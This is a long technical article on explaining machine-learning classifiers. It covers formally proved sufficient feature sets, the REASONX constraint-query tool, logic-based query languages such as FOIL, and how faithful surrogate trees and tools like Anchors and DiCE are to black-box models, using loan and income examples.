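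Some programs look for contrastive sets first and then compute their hitting sets. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that this is often faster than searching directly for the smallest sufficient set, although finding a minimum hitting set is also hard in the worst case. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that, for a decision tree, a program can list all the contrastive sets for a case in polynomial time. This isn't possible in general for the sufficient sets, because there can be exponentially many.

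Proving which conditions are enough to fix the answer is useful even for a tree. The path for each case is already a readable rule, but it often contains conditions that make no difference. Marques-Silva discusses a tree for the game tic-tac-toe in which the path for one board tests five squares. The top-right and bottom-right squares are enough to fix the answer, whatever the other three contain.

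### From exact values to ranges

A sufficient set covers more inputs than the original case, but only those that share the case's exact values for the features in the set. {income, debt}, for example, guarantees approval for an income of exactly 5 and a debt of exactly 1, but not for an income of 6. In *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023) extend each exact value to a set of values that can't be made any larger without losing the guarantee. In symbols, they replace xᵢ = vᵢ with xᵢ ∈ Eᵢ, where Eᵢ contains vᵢ.

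The program takes the features in some order and moves each bound outwards, asking the solver at every step whether the answer is still certain. With debt at 1, income can rise without limit and fall to 3. With income anywhere in that range, debt can fall to 0 and rise to 2. The result is a rule:

if income ≥ 3 and debt ≤ 2, then approve.

The applicant now knows that their income could fall by 2 and their debt could rise by 1, even at the same time, without affecting the decision. The bare feature set shows which facts matter, and the ranges show how far each one can change. The ranges still leave out the other route to approval. Someone with an income of 1 and a guarantor also gets the loan.

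Izza and colleagues work through a less obvious case, in which a model turns marks out of 10 into a grade. The final score is the larger of the project mark R and 0.3Q + 0.6X + 0.1H, where Q, X and H are the quiz, exam and homework marks. A score of at least 9 earns an A, and a score from 7 up to 9 earns a B. A student with Q = 5, X = 10, H = 5 and R = 8 gets a B, and {Q, R} is a sufficient set.

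To see how far Q can rise, the program sets X and H to their highest values, 10 each, which gives 0.3Q + 7. This stays below 9 when Q is less than about 6.67. Because the program moves in steps of 0.2, it stops at 6.6. The finished rule is that a quiz mark from 0 to 6.6 and a project mark from 7 to 8.8 guarantee a B. The true upper limits are slightly higher, so the step size makes the rule narrower than necessary but never false.

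Ranges for separate features always form a box, but some boundaries aren't box-shaped. Take the lender who grants a loan if income plus savings is at least 5, and an applicant with an income of 4 and savings of 3. Widening the income range first gives the rule "income at least 2 and savings at least 3", while widening the savings range first gives "income at least 4 and savings at least 1". Both rules are true and neither can be widened further, but the lender's actual boundary is a sloping line, which no single box can match. Describing it exactly requires a constraint that combines the two features, such as the linear constraints in REASONX.

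### Describing the whole model

Someone who has to approve a model for use, such as a regulator, may want to know the conditions for all its answers. TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in the mid-1990s, extracts a decision tree from a neural network. In ordinary tree learning, only a few training cases reach the lower branches, so the tests chosen there can be almost arbitrary. TREPAN generates more inputs that meet a branch's conditions and has the network classify them. It first grows the branch where a further test could raise fidelity most. It also allows tests of the form "at least m of these n conditions". For example, a single test can require at least two of these three conditions: income of at least 3, debt of at most 2, and a guarantor. This would otherwise take several branches.

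GLocalX, by Setzu and colleagues (2021), merges rules for single predictions into rules for the whole model. It repeatedly picks two sets of rules that cover many of the same records. If overlapping rules have the same conclusion, it joins them into a more general rule. If their conclusions conflict, it narrows one of them. It accepts a merge only if the result balances fidelity and simplicity better.

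Joining two rules can introduce errors that neither contained. Suppose one rule predicts approval for incomes from 3 to 5 with debt of at most 2, and another predicts approval for incomes from 4 to 8 with debt of at most 1. Joining their ranges gives incomes from 3 to 8 with debt of at most 2. This covers an applicant with an income of 7 and a debt of 2, whom neither original rule covered. The lender in the example would approve this applicant, but another model that fits both original rules might not.

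Ribeiro and colleagues use a simpler method to cover more of a model. They choose a fixed number of anchors that together apply to as many validation cases as possible, and leave each anchor unchanged.

A decision set is an unordered collection of if-then rules. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) build one by listing conditions that occur often in the data and choosing a combination of rules that is accurate and short, with little overlap. If the labels are a black-box model's predictions instead of recorded outcomes, the decision set becomes a surrogate for that model.

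Because the rules have no order, a user can read each one separately. But Marques-Silva points out that this also allows rules with different conclusions to overlap, so that both apply to the same input, and allows gaps, where no rule applies. Suppose a decision set for the lender contains "if income is at least 3, approve" and "if debt is above 2, refuse". Both rules apply to an applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 4, and neither applies to one with an income of 2 and a debt of 1. A default answer fills the gaps but doesn't resolve the overlaps. Collections of anchors can overlap in the same way, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest alerting the user when this happens.

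Rule lists solve both problems by putting the rules in order and using the first one that applies. The cost is that no rule after the first can be read on its own. One of Marques-Silva's examples is a list that decides whether an animal is a dolphin:

1. If it has gills, no.
2. Otherwise, if it has many teeth, yes.
3. Otherwise, if its length is 4, no.
4. Otherwise, yes.

The last line looks unconditional, but it applies only to animals with no gills, few teeth and a length other than 4. In a list of 20 rules, a user has to work out what the other 19 exclude to interpret the last one. Some of those exclusions may not matter. An animal of length 5 with no gills and few teeth reaches the last line, but it would still count as a dolphin if it had many teeth, so its sufficient set contains only {gills, length}.

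### What a proof is worth, and what it costs

Marques-Silva's main objection to sampling methods such as Anchors is that they are unsound, meaning that inputs with different answers can fit the same explanation. One explanation in the literature fits both an approved and a declined loan application. The criticism is fair if a bank presents an anchor as an exact rule, but less fair to the method itself, which explicitly allows exceptions on up to 5% of the sampled variations and guarantees that limit only with high probability. A user who wants a rough idea of how a model behaves may not mind these exceptions, but a high average precision is little help to an applicant who meets every condition of a rule and still gets the opposite answer.

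Proved rules have no exceptions, but they can be long. Izza and colleagues tested their method on 38 data sets, using random forests of 100 trees each, and the length of the rules varied.

| Data set | Features | Average size of the sufficient set | Average time for the widened rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 9 | 2.2 | 0.14 seconds |
| Census incomes | 12 | 5.6 | 0.40 seconds |
| German borrowers | 21 | 12.3 | 4.20 seconds |
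| Spam emails | 57 | 18.9 | 0.94 seconds |
| Sonar signals | 60 | 35.9 | 4.10 seconds |

Few people could use a rule with 36 conditions. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) accepts that formal explanations can be too large to understand, and describes research on probabilistic versions that drop some features and, in exchange, allow a small, bounded chance of a different answer. This makes the formal approach more like Anchors. Proofs also cover inputs that could never occur, and excluding those inputs can change which features the explanation needs.

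Explaining these forests took about 7 seconds on average over all the data sets on an ordinary laptop, and the longest time was under two and a half minutes, even though explaining a random forest is computationally hard in the worst case. For decision trees and models in which a higher input never lowers the output, finding one sufficient set takes only polynomial time.

Neural networks are much harder. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that each query to the solver is an NP-complete problem, for which no known algorithm is fast in every case, and that earlier methods need about one query per input feature. An image can have thousands of features. The paper's method starts with a simplified network, built so that any set of features sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. The resulting explanation may contain unnecessary features, so the program gradually restores detail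 until it can show that the set is minimal.

The largest networks in this line of work have tens of millions of parameters. According to *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), explaining one image on such a network takes about an hour, even with a much faster algorithm. The networks also had to be trained to be easier to verify, and the experiments cover only feedforward networks with ReLU activations, which turn negative values into zero.

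*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calculates bounds on the network's output and uses them to discard irrelevant features, without testing features in a fixed order. On medium and large networks, it produced smaller explanations in less time than VeriX+, an earlier method. Because the bounds are approximate, an explanation can still include features that a true minimal explanation would leave out. The paper provides a way to measure how far from minimal the explanation could be.

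The definition of a sufficient set lets the remaining pixels take any value, but proofs for image networks usually let each one change by at most a small fixed amount. A user can therefore rely on the explanation for slightly altered versions of the image, but not for every image that shares the chosen pixels.

When a model is too large for these methods, one can still prove things about a surrogate decision tree. The proof holds for every input to the tree, but it applies to the original model only where the two agree. REASONX uses a surrogate tree whenever the model it explains isn't itself a decision tree.

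## How can a user question a model about a partly described case?

An applicant may want to ask about an income without stating their savings, or an auditor about everyone under 35. Most explanation methods can't answer such questions because they start by running the model on a complete case. REASONX turns the paths of a decision tree into inequalities, adds the user's inequalities, and finds the inputs that satisfy them all.

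### An algebra of conditions

Each path becomes a conjunction of linear inequalities, which compare a weighted sum of features with a number. "Income plus savings is below 5" is linear, but "income times savings is below 6" is not. State and colleagues call a set of such conjunctions a theory. A theory is a disjunction, so an input satisfies it if it satisfies at least one of the conjunctions. For example, two paths in the imaginary bank's tree end in a refusal, and together they form the theory "income below 30,000, or income at least 30,000 and debt at least 10,000".

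Each variable names both a case and a feature. For example, A.income is applicant A's income and B.income is applicant B's, so a condition can link the two, as in B.income = A.income. Users build queries from seven operators.

| Operator | What it returns |
|---|---|
| inst | The conditions on every path in a given tree that leads to a given answer with at least a given confidence |
| { } | The conditions the user has stated |
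| cross | Every way of joining one conjunction from each of several theories |
| sat | Only those conjunctions that some input can satisfy |
| projection | The same conditions, restated in terms of chosen features or cases |
| inf | Each conjunction, with the added condition that some quantity, usually a distance, takes its lowest value |
| relax | Each conjunction with its strict inequalities tightened slightly, so that "below 3" becomes "at most 3 − ε" for a tiny ε |

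All seven operations return a theory, so the algebra is closed, just as adding two whole numbers always gives another whole number. A path, a case, a user's requirement and an answer all have the same form, so a user can add a condition to an answer, or test the answer against another model, without translating it first. If nothing satisfies the conditions, or the quantity being minimised can fall without limit, inf returns an impossible condition such as 0 = 1, which is still a theory.

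Users can work in Python instead of writing in this algebra. They declare a case, state or withdraw conditions, and ask for a solution. The Python layer passes the query to a program written in constraint logic programming, where the programmer states logical rules and numerical constraints and the system searches for values that satisfy them. This program has a clause for each operator that closely follows the operator's definition. State and colleagues argue that this makes it easier to check that the tool computes what the algebra specifies. The solver rounds numbers, so its results can differ slightly from the exact answer. In one demonstration, it returns a boundary of 1003.99999 instead of 1004.

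### Questioning the lender

A lender might refuse a loan when income plus savings is below 5, with both measured in tens of thousands. State and colleagues work through a tree with this rule, though they don't name its two features.

Applicant A has an income of 2 and savings of 2, and asks why the lender refused. The inst operator supplies the condition on the only path to a refusal, A.income + A.savings < 5. The cross operator joins this condition to A's values, and sat keeps the result because 2 + 2 is less than 5. REASONX then reports the condition as the factual rule.

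A then asks what would have led to a loan at the same income. The user declares another applicant, B, whom the tree must accept, and adds B.income = A.income. The path to acceptance gives B.income + B.savings ≥ 5. Since B's income must be 2, projecting the result onto B leaves

B.income = 2 and B.savings ≥ 3.

This is the counterfactual region. To find the nearest point in it, inf minimises the sum of the changes in income and savings. Each change is an absolute value, which isn't linear, so REASONX introduces an extra variable t for each feature, requires both B − A ≤ t and A − B ≤ t, and minimises the sum of the t's. Income doesn't need to change and savings must change by at least 1, so the nearest point is (2, 3).

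That point also fitted a rule based on savings alone and a rule based on income times savings. The region doesn't separate the three rules either, because a region describes the model only within the limits the user has set, and at an income of 2 each rule requires savings of at least 3. To tell the rules apart, the user has to remove the condition on income. The region then becomes B.income + B.savings ≥ 5, which neither of the other rules would produce.

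### Leaving the savings open

Suppose the user states only that A's income is 2 and that the lender refused. REASONX works out that A's savings must be below 3. The counterfactual region for B is the same as before, so everyone refused at this income can use the same target. For accepted applicants with an income of 2, savings must be at least 3. The profile therefore includes both refused and accepted applicants. State and colleagues point out that a sufficient feature set isn't defined for such a profile, because there is no single decision for the features to guarantee.

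When a user asks for the nearest point, A could have savings of 2.9, 2.99 or 2.999 and B could have 3, so the distance between them can be as small as one likes but never zero. The inf operator would set the distance to zero, which contradicts the other conditions, and the query would have no answer. The relax operator avoids this by changing A.savings < 3 to A.savings ≤ 3 − ε. If ε is 0.01, the nearest pair is a refused applicant with savings of 2.99 and an accepted one with 3. The paper swaps these values, giving the refused applicant 3 and the accepted applicant 3 − ε, which puts both on the wrong side of the lender's threshold.

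Even the corrected answer is easy to misread, because it describes the member of the profile who came closest to getting a loan. An applicant with no savings still needs 3, not another 0.01. For a partly specified case, the region is more useful than the nearest point.

A region can also mislead, because it may not apply to everyone who fits a partial description. In the 2023 example of a person aged 30 with a capital loss of at least 1,000, State and colleagues ask for someone who gets a different answer from the model, is no younger, and has a capital loss at least 500 higher. The resulting region is an age of at least 30, a capital loss of at least 1,500 and at least 40 hours of work a week. (The printed answer attaches the 1,500 to the original person, an obvious slip.) A loss of 1,500 meets the request for someone who started at 1,000, but someone who started at 2,000 would need 2,500.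 The region includes both because projection keeps every value that works for at least one person who fits the profile. A user can avoid misreading it by keeping both the original person and the new one in the answer, where the condition "at least 500 higher" remains visible.

### When there is no answer

A query with no solution can be the most informative kind. State and colleagues illustrate this with an invented conversation about a refused loan. The 35-year-old applicant learns that either paying off a car lease or being 45 would get the loan. The age option seems odd, so the applicant asks about people aged 35 or younger whose other details are the same, and learns that the model always refuses them.

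To reach that conclusion, REASONX looks for an accepted applicant who fits the profile and finds that none can exist. No number of examples could establish this. Under the lender's rule, an applicant with an income of 2 needs savings of at least 3 to be accepted. If the profile limits savings to at most 2.5, both conditions cannot hold, so sat removes the only conjunction. The conclusion is reliable only if the query sets no minimum confidence, because REASONX leaves out accepting paths that fall below the minimum.

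The end of the conversation is less convincing. The applicant asks how to reverse the decision and is told that any age above 35 would be enough. If that is true, the smallest change would have been far less than ten years, and the earlier option of being 45 was wrong.

### Asking two models at once

A lender may replace its model while an applicant is still saving. Suppose the new model refuses when income plus savings is below 6. To find out what would satisfy both models, the user requires the old and new trees to refuse A and accept B, with the income still fixed at 2. B's income and savings must then total at least 5 for the old tree and at least 6 for the new one, so the shared region is savings of at least 4.

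The nearest point under the old model, (2, 3), adds up to only 5, so the new model would refuse an applicant who had saved just enough to reach it. The two regions also show precisely what changed, since savings from 3 up to 4 are enough for the old model but not for the new one.

State and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Adult Income, a widely used set of 48,842 records for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. To imitate retraining, they split the records into halves and trained a small tree on each. They then asked both trees about a 61-year-old white man in private employment, for whom both predicted the lower income. The counterfactual had to keep his race, sex and type of employer, and could not lower his age or education. Each tree then changed its prediction for two separate ranges of capital gain, which is profit from selling assets.

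| | Lower range | Upper range | Nearest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tree | Above 5,095.5, up to 5,316.5 | Above 7,055.5 | 5,095.51 |
| Retrained tree | Above 5,119, up to 5,316.5 | Above 7,073.5 | 5,119.01 |

State and colleagues found the gains that work for both trees by adding the original tree's region as a condition in the query about the retrained tree. The result is the retrained tree's own region, because each range in that region lies inside one of the original tree's ranges.

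The original tree's nearest point, 5,095.51, fails in the retrained tree by about $23. A minimised counterfactual always lies just across a boundary, here by the 0.01 that State and colleagues chose for ε, so even a small shift in the boundary can invalidate it. REASONX minimises separately within each region and also returned 7,055.51 for the upper range, but that point fails in the retrained tree too.

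The ranges also show a gap that neither tree's nearest point could reveal. For gains between 5,316.5 and 7,055.5, the original tree either predicts the lower income or predicts the higher one with too little confidence to meet the query's requirement. Someone who saw only the figure 5,095.51 might aim for 6,000 to be safe, and would land in the gap. A gain of 5,200 or 8,000 would work in both trees.

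The user needs both models to make this comparison. An applicant can't query a model that the lender hasn't trained yet, and the work by State and colleagues doesn't claim any guarantee against future changes.

### Comparing reasons and testing for bias

The two models can also be of different types. In another demonstration, one is a decision tree and the other is a surrogate tree for XGBoost, a large ensemble. Both predict that a particular person earns more than $50,000. The decision tree's factual rule requires a capital gain above 7,055.5 and an age over 20, while the surrogate's rule requires a capital gain above 7,073.5 and an education level of at most 12.5.

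State and colleagues conclude that the models rely on different features, which is true of the paths this person followed. But the user can't infer from those paths that more education would lead the ensemble to predict a lower income. REASONX reports every condition on the path, including any that make no difference to the prediction, and people with more education may reach the same prediction by another path. To find out whether more education would lower the predicted income, the user would have to ask for a counterfactual in which only education changes.

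State and colleagues use this kind of query to look for bias. For each of 1,000 people, they fix every feature except one or two sensitive ones and ask whether any values of those would reverse the prediction.

| Model and tree depth | Age alone | Sex alone | Age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, depth 3 | 4.3% | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| Decision tree, depth 5 | 9.5% | 12.0% | 17.5% |
| Surrogate for XGBoost, depth 3 | 5.1% | 6.9% | 13.2% |
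| Surrogate for XGBoost, depth 5 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 10.1% |

Changing race alone never reversed a prediction. State and colleagues treat a reversal as initial evidence of discrimination that calls for further investigation. The absence of reversals is weaker evidence against discrimination, because the test ignores features that may stand in for race. The surrogate results are also hard to interpret, because the share of reversals for sex falls from 6.9% to 4.8% as the surrogate gets deeper, even though the XGBoost model stays the same. At least some of the difference must therefore come from the surrogate.

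### Where REASONX stops

REASONX works on tables of data, and its conditions must be linear, so it can't represent the boundary "income times savings is at least 6" exactly, although a tree could approximate it in steps. The demonstrations all involve two classes. State and colleagues expect that adding more classes would be easy, but that extending the method to images or text would not.

The number of path combinations grows quickly. If a tree has four paths to each answer, a query about one refused and one accepted applicant has 16 combinations. If both applicants must also get those answers from another tree of the same shape, there are 256. Many of these are impossible, but `sat` removes them only after `cross` has generated them. REASONX also starts over whenever the user revises a question.

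Categories and whole numbers create a different problem. REASONX represents each category as a variable that must be 0 or 1, and finding a minimum with such variables is NP-hard. To keep the search manageable, the solver returns only one best assignment of whole-number values for each conjunction. In an example from State and colleagues, x and y can each be 0 or 1, and the solver minimises the difference between them. It returns x = 0 and y = 0 but not the equally good x = 1 and y = 1. (The paper gives the difference in the missed solution as 1, but it must be 0.) The answers are correct but incomplete. If two types of employment were equally good for an applicant, a query for the nearest counterfactual might show only one. A query that asks for the whole region, without minimising, doesn't have this restriction.

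The algebra also has no operator for "whatever the value". Suppose an applicant wants to know how much savings would secure the loan at any income, including none. Projecting the accepted cases onto savings would give every amount that works for *some* income, which doesn't answer the question. The user can instead project the refused cases, which satisfy income + savings < 5. This gives savings "below 5", so savings of at least 5 are always enough. But the user has to get from "below 5" to "at least 5" outside the algebra.

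### Query languages based on logic

A language with both "for all" and "there is" can express such questions directly. Arenas, Baez and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability*, proposed one called FOIL for models whose features are all yes-or-no. Its variables stand for partial instances, in which each feature is 1, 0 or unknown (written ⊥). FOIL adds two basic statements to first-order logic. Pos(x) means that x is complete and the model classifies it as positive, and x ⊆ y means that y agrees with x on every feature known in x.

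In their example, a bank's model uses seven features, the fifth and sixth of which are having children and being married. To ask whether the model would accept anyone who is married without children, a user writes

∃x (Pos(x) ∧ (⊥, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥, 0, 1, ⊥) ⊆ x).

To ask whether the model accepts everyone who fits a profile p, the user writes

∀y ((p ⊆ y ∧ y is complete) → Pos(y)).

FOIL could therefore handle partly specified cases two years before the first REASONX papers, although the 2026 paper's comparison of methods omits it. REASONX can return a range of incomes that the user didn't know in advance, while a FOIL query checks whether a statement is true. Arenas and colleagues built a prototype that converts ordinary decision trees, including those with numerical features, to yes-or-no form. But a finite list of yes-or-no thresholds can't exactly represent a sloping boundary such as income plus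 savings = 5.

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) prove in *ExplAIner* that FOIL is too weak in one respect and too powerful in another. It can express that a sufficient feature set is minimal, but not that it is the smallest, because FOIL can compare two partial instances only when one extends the other, and it cannot count.

The proof uses a model that accepts an applicant if every feature in one group is "yes" or every feature in another group is "yes". For an applicant whose features are all "yes", each group is a sufficient set. If the groups are the same size, both are smallest sufficient sets, but if one has an extra feature, only the smaller group is. Once the groups are large enough, no FOIL formula of a given length can distinguish these two cases.

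A FOIL query can alternate "there is" and "for all" any number of times. Complexity theorists sort problems with such alternations into levels, which together form the polynomial hierarchy. Arenas and colleagues show that, for every level, some fixed FOIL query is at least as hard to evaluate as the problems in that level, even when the model is a decision tree.

Queries in the new language ExplAIner can compare partial instances by their number of known features, and the language restricts how quantifiers may alternate. A program can evaluate any given query with a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, which decides whether some assignment of values makes a logical formula true. This requires a type of model that allows a quick check of whether every completion of a partial instance gets the same answer, such as decision trees and some kinds of logical circuit.

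Checking an explanation is easier than finding one, so Arenas and colleagues define a narrower language, Opt-FOIL, for the search. The program finds some explanation by settling one feature at a time, then repeatedly uses the solver to look for a better one until there is none. The number of solver calls is at most polynomial in the number of features. The user decides what "better" means, such as having fewer features or requiring a smaller change. For an accepted applicant, the smallest change that reverses the answer shows how secure the decision is. Opt-FOIL can also find the largest change that leaves the answer the same, but a smaller change might still reverse the answer.

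### Bertossi's answer-set programs

The languages of Arenas and colleagues are efficient only with access to the model's structure. *An ASP-Based Approach to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (Bertossi, 2020) presents a declarative approach that also works when the classifier is a black box. It uses answer-set programming (ASP), in which the programmer states rules and a solver finds the sets of facts consistent with them.

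Bertossi's longer paper, *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (2020), sets out the general program. It starts with the original case and a list of the values each feature can take. The central rule requires the program to replace one current value with another from the list as long as the classifier still gives the unwanted answer. The solver explores the possible choices, and another rule collects the changes that reversed the answer.

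The program can also compute a responsibility score for each of the original values. A value gets the highest score if changing it alone reverses the answer, and a lower score if other values must change too. Users can query the results and add rules about the domain, which Bertossi argues is much harder with a purely procedural method.

The answers are individual changed cases and scores, not regions. Because the values come from finite lists, someone has to divide a feature such as income into bands first. The number of possible cases can also be very large, since ten features with five values each allow almost 9.8 million combinations. With a black box, the solver can't inspect the model's conditions to rule out whole groups of cases, as REASONX can with a tree.

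## How far is a stated rule true of the model?

When REASONX explains a surrogate tree, its regions are true of the tree but not necessarily of the black box that made the decision. A user can check whether a counterfactual such as (2, 3) works with one query to the black box, but no number of successful queries can confirm a whole region. If a query fails, the region has exceptions, and it then matters how many there are and where they lie.

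### Fidelity, precision and coverage

Let f be the black box, g the surrogate, and D a distribution, which specifies how likely each input is. For an input x drawn from D and a rule "if A, then c":

fidelity = P(g(x) = f(x))

precision = P(f(x) = c, given that x meets A)

coverage = P(x meets A)

All three depend on D. *MAnchors* (2025) follows the original Anchors paper in measuring precision over altered versions of the case being explained, while *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) measures it over the distribution of the data. So one rule can have two different precisions for the same model. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an earlier paper by the developers of Anchors, points out that no program can compute precision exactly for every model and distribution.

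Every input follows exactly one path, or rule, through a surrogate tree, so the tree's fidelity is the average precision of its rules, weighted by their coverage. Fidelity can therefore be high even when one rule has low precision.

| Rule | Applicants covered | Black box agrees | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income at least 30,000: grant | 600 | 594 | 99% |
| Income below 30,000, no guarantor: refuse | 350 | 346 | 99% |
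| Income below 30,000, guarantor: grant | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| **All** | **1,000** | **950** | **95%** |

A refused applicant with a low income and no guarantor asks what would get the loan approved. According to the tree, finding a guarantor would, but the black box rejects 40 of the 50 applicants who have one. Counterfactual regions are especially prone to this mismatch because they point people to a part of the input space where the tree may have had few cases to learn from.

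REASONX offers some protection because it records a fidelity for each path, so a user who requires at least 95% would never see the third rule. But a rule with high fidelity can still be unreliable in part of its region. The first rule has six exceptions among 600 applicants. If the user adds the condition "debt above 50,000" and only eight applicants remain, including all six exceptions, the precision drops from 99% to 25%. State and colleagues therefore warn that narrowing a region can change its fidelity substantially unless the original fidelity was 100%, and that the tool has to estimate it again.

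### How well small trees copy a black box

State and colleagues evaluated surrogate trees for an XGBoost black box on five data sets about income and credit. Each tree was at most three tests deep. A global tree copied the black box everywhere, while a local tree copied it only near one case. The answer rate is the share of 100 cases for which REASONX found at least one counterfactual region.

| Data set | Global fidelity | Answer rate | Local fidelity | Answer rate |
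|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.921 | 93% | 0.946 | 100% |
| South German Credit | 0.767 | 77% | 0.952 | 65% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.983 | 99% | 0.874 | 100% |
| Default of Credit Card Clients | 0.921 | 92% | 0.994 | 96% |
| Australian Credit Approval | 0.905 | 90% | 0.991 | 80% |

The global tree for South German Credit disagreed with the black box on almost one case in four. Even this figure may make the tree look more faithful than it is. In these records, 70% of borrowers belong to the larger class, so a surrogate that gave everyone the same answer would probably agree with the black box on around 70% of cases.

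Local trees did better on four of the five data sets, but their figures also need careful interpretation. State and colleagues attribute the 65% answer rate to neighbourhoods so narrow that they never reached the decision boundary. If the black box makes the same prediction for every input in the neighbourhood, a tree can match it perfectly there and still contain no counterfactual region.

The global trees' answer rates are close to their fidelity because REASONX has no path to the right answer, and so returns nothing, when the tree and the black box disagree about a case. No answer is better for the user than a wrong one, but the missing answers complicate any comparison with a tool that always answers.

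### The comparison with Anchors

State and colleagues compared the factual rules from REASONX with those from Anchors on 100 people from the Adult Income dataset. They again used XGBoost as the black box and a global tree of depth 3.

| Tool | Required confidence | Answer rate | Precision | Coverage | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 0.80 | 100% | 0.887 | 0.234 | 1.62 |
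| Anchors | 0.95 | 100% | 0.930 | 0.174 | 2.66 |
| REASONX | 0.80 | 81% | 0.964 | 0.607 | 2.98 |
| REASONX | 0.95 | 70% | 0.979 | 0.694 | 2.97 |

At a required confidence of 0.95, REASONX's rules were more precise than those of Anchors and covered four times as many people. But REASONX's coverage rose as the requirement became stricter. A stricter requirement should produce narrower rules, as it did for Anchors. State and colleagues attribute the rise to the falling number of answers. The tree's rules are fixed, so a stricter requirement can only remove some of them.

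Assuming that both rows of the table use the same 100 people, the rules that dropped out between 0.80 and 0.95 were, on average, narrower and less reliable than those that remained. At 0.80, the 81 rules have a total coverage of 81 × 0.607, or about 49.2. At 0.95, the total for 70 rules is about 48.6. The 11 rules that dropped out therefore covered only about 5% of people each, on average. By the same calculation, their precision was about 87%.

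The missing cases can't account for the whole difference in coverage. Even if all 30 counted as zero, REASONX's average would be 0.49, nearly three times that of Anchors. Its lead in precision is much less secure, because it would disappear if the 30 missing rules had an average precision of about 82%. Eleven of them averaged 87%. The other 19 belong to people for whom the tree was less than 80% confident or gave a different answer from the black box, so they could easily bring the average for all 30 down to that level.

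Anchors also fell short of the 0.95 precision it was set to reach, and its figures come from its own software. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) checked its rules independently in *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees*. They used decision trees as the models because a program can calculate a rule's precision exactly for a tree. For each path, the program multiplies the number of values allowed for each feature to get the number of inputs on that path. In one of their examples, fixing a single feature leaves 16 possible inputs, 15 of which get the same answer, so the precision is 15/16, or 93.75%.

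When Anchors was set to a precision of 0.95 on an Adult Income tree, its rules' average precision over all possible inputs was 76.8% if it sampled from the data and 93.7% if it sampled uniformly. The first figure is low partly because Anchors sampled from one distribution and was tested on another. Uniform sampling removed this mismatch, but Anchors still reached 95% on only one of seven data sets, and its precision was 32% on a data set describing textures. Its rules also included features that the tree had not tested for the case being explained. On Adult Income, these made up more than a quarter of the features in the average rule.

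*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) applied a stricter test to boosted trees, counting a rule as "optimistic" if even one possible input broke it. The test failed 99.7% of the anchors for German borrowers and 80.5% for Adult Income, but only 3.0% for a data set on lending. Anchors openly allows such exceptions. However, *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* quotes its developers as saying that, once the anchor holds, changes to the other features "do not matter". A user who took that literally would be wrong about most of these rules.

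### The comparison with DiCE

DiCE, by Mothilal and colleagues (2020), generates several counterfactuals at once and can make them more varied by letting them be further from the original case. State and colleagues turned this option off and measured the distance from each person to the nearest counterfactual. Changing a category adds 1 to this distance, as does moving a number across its whole range.

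DiCE found counterfactuals for everyone, at a mean distance of 1.036 when it produced two per person and 0.821 when it produced five. REASONX, with a tree of depth 3, found counterfactuals for 96% of people, at a mean distance of 0.065.

The comparison favours REASONX because REASONX minimises exactly the distance being reported, while DiCE searches among generated candidates using its default settings. When State and colleagues forbade changes to race and sex, DiCE's distance for two counterfactuals fell from 1.036 to 0.727. Forbidding changes can't bring the true nearest point closer, so DiCE cannot have been finding it. REASONX's distance rose slightly, from 0.065 to 0.067, as expected.

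Another difference is that DiCE looks for inputs that change the black box's answer, whereas REASONX finds the nearest input that changes the surrogate tree's answer. A small error in the tree's boundary is enough to leave the black box's answer unchanged at that point. State and colleagues don't report how many of these points changed the black box's answer in this comparison. REASONX can check a single point with one query, but a bank that discarded the points that failed might have an answer rate well below 96%.

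### Estimating fidelity inside a region

To estimate a rule's precision over a whole region, REASONX samples 10,000 points. It starts at a point inside the region, picks a random direction, moves to a random point along that line within the region, and repeats. In the long run, this spreads the points uniformly over the region. The estimate is the share of points for which the black box gives the answer that the rule predicts, so it measures precision under a uniform distribution.

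REASONX estimates fidelity only when every numerical feature has an upper and a lower limit and every category or whole-number feature has a single value. Otherwise it reports the fidelity as not available. A region such as "savings at least 3" has no upper limit, so the user has to choose one, and the choice can change the result. Suppose the surrogate grants the loan from savings of 3, but the black box grants it only from 5. The estimated fidelity is 80% if savings are capped at 13 and 98% if they are capped at 103. If most real applicants in the region have savings between 3 and 5, the rule is wrong for most of them under either cap.

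One of State and colleagues' regions shows how far a uniform sample can differ from the population. It covers men in private employment aged 41 to 90 who work between 1 and 99 hours a week and have capital gains of up to 4,243.5, with race and education fixed. The estimated fidelity is 0.9982, so the black box's prediction differed from the rule's at about 18 of the 10,000 sampled points. But about half of the 10,000 points represent people over 65, about half represent people working more than 50 hours a week, and nearly all represent people with some capital gain, which most people don't have.

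The error could go in either direction, since the disagreements might also lie in combinations of feature values that never occur. State and colleagues acknowledge that uniform sampling ignores correlations between features. They chose it because realistic sampling would require another data set, which might contain too few people in the region to be useful.

### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should make such decisions with models that people can read instead of explaining black boxes. Explanations, she writes, "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the black box everywhere could replace it, so any explanation that can't replace it must disagree with it somewhere. If the two agree 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a user who can't tell which one has no reason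 to trust any of them, or the black box.

Rudin's second objection is that an explanation can match the model's answers for the wrong reasons. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the American records she has studied. A surrogate could therefore predict arrests from race and agree closely with a black box that never uses race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Fidelity can't reveal the problem, because it measures only how often the answers agree.

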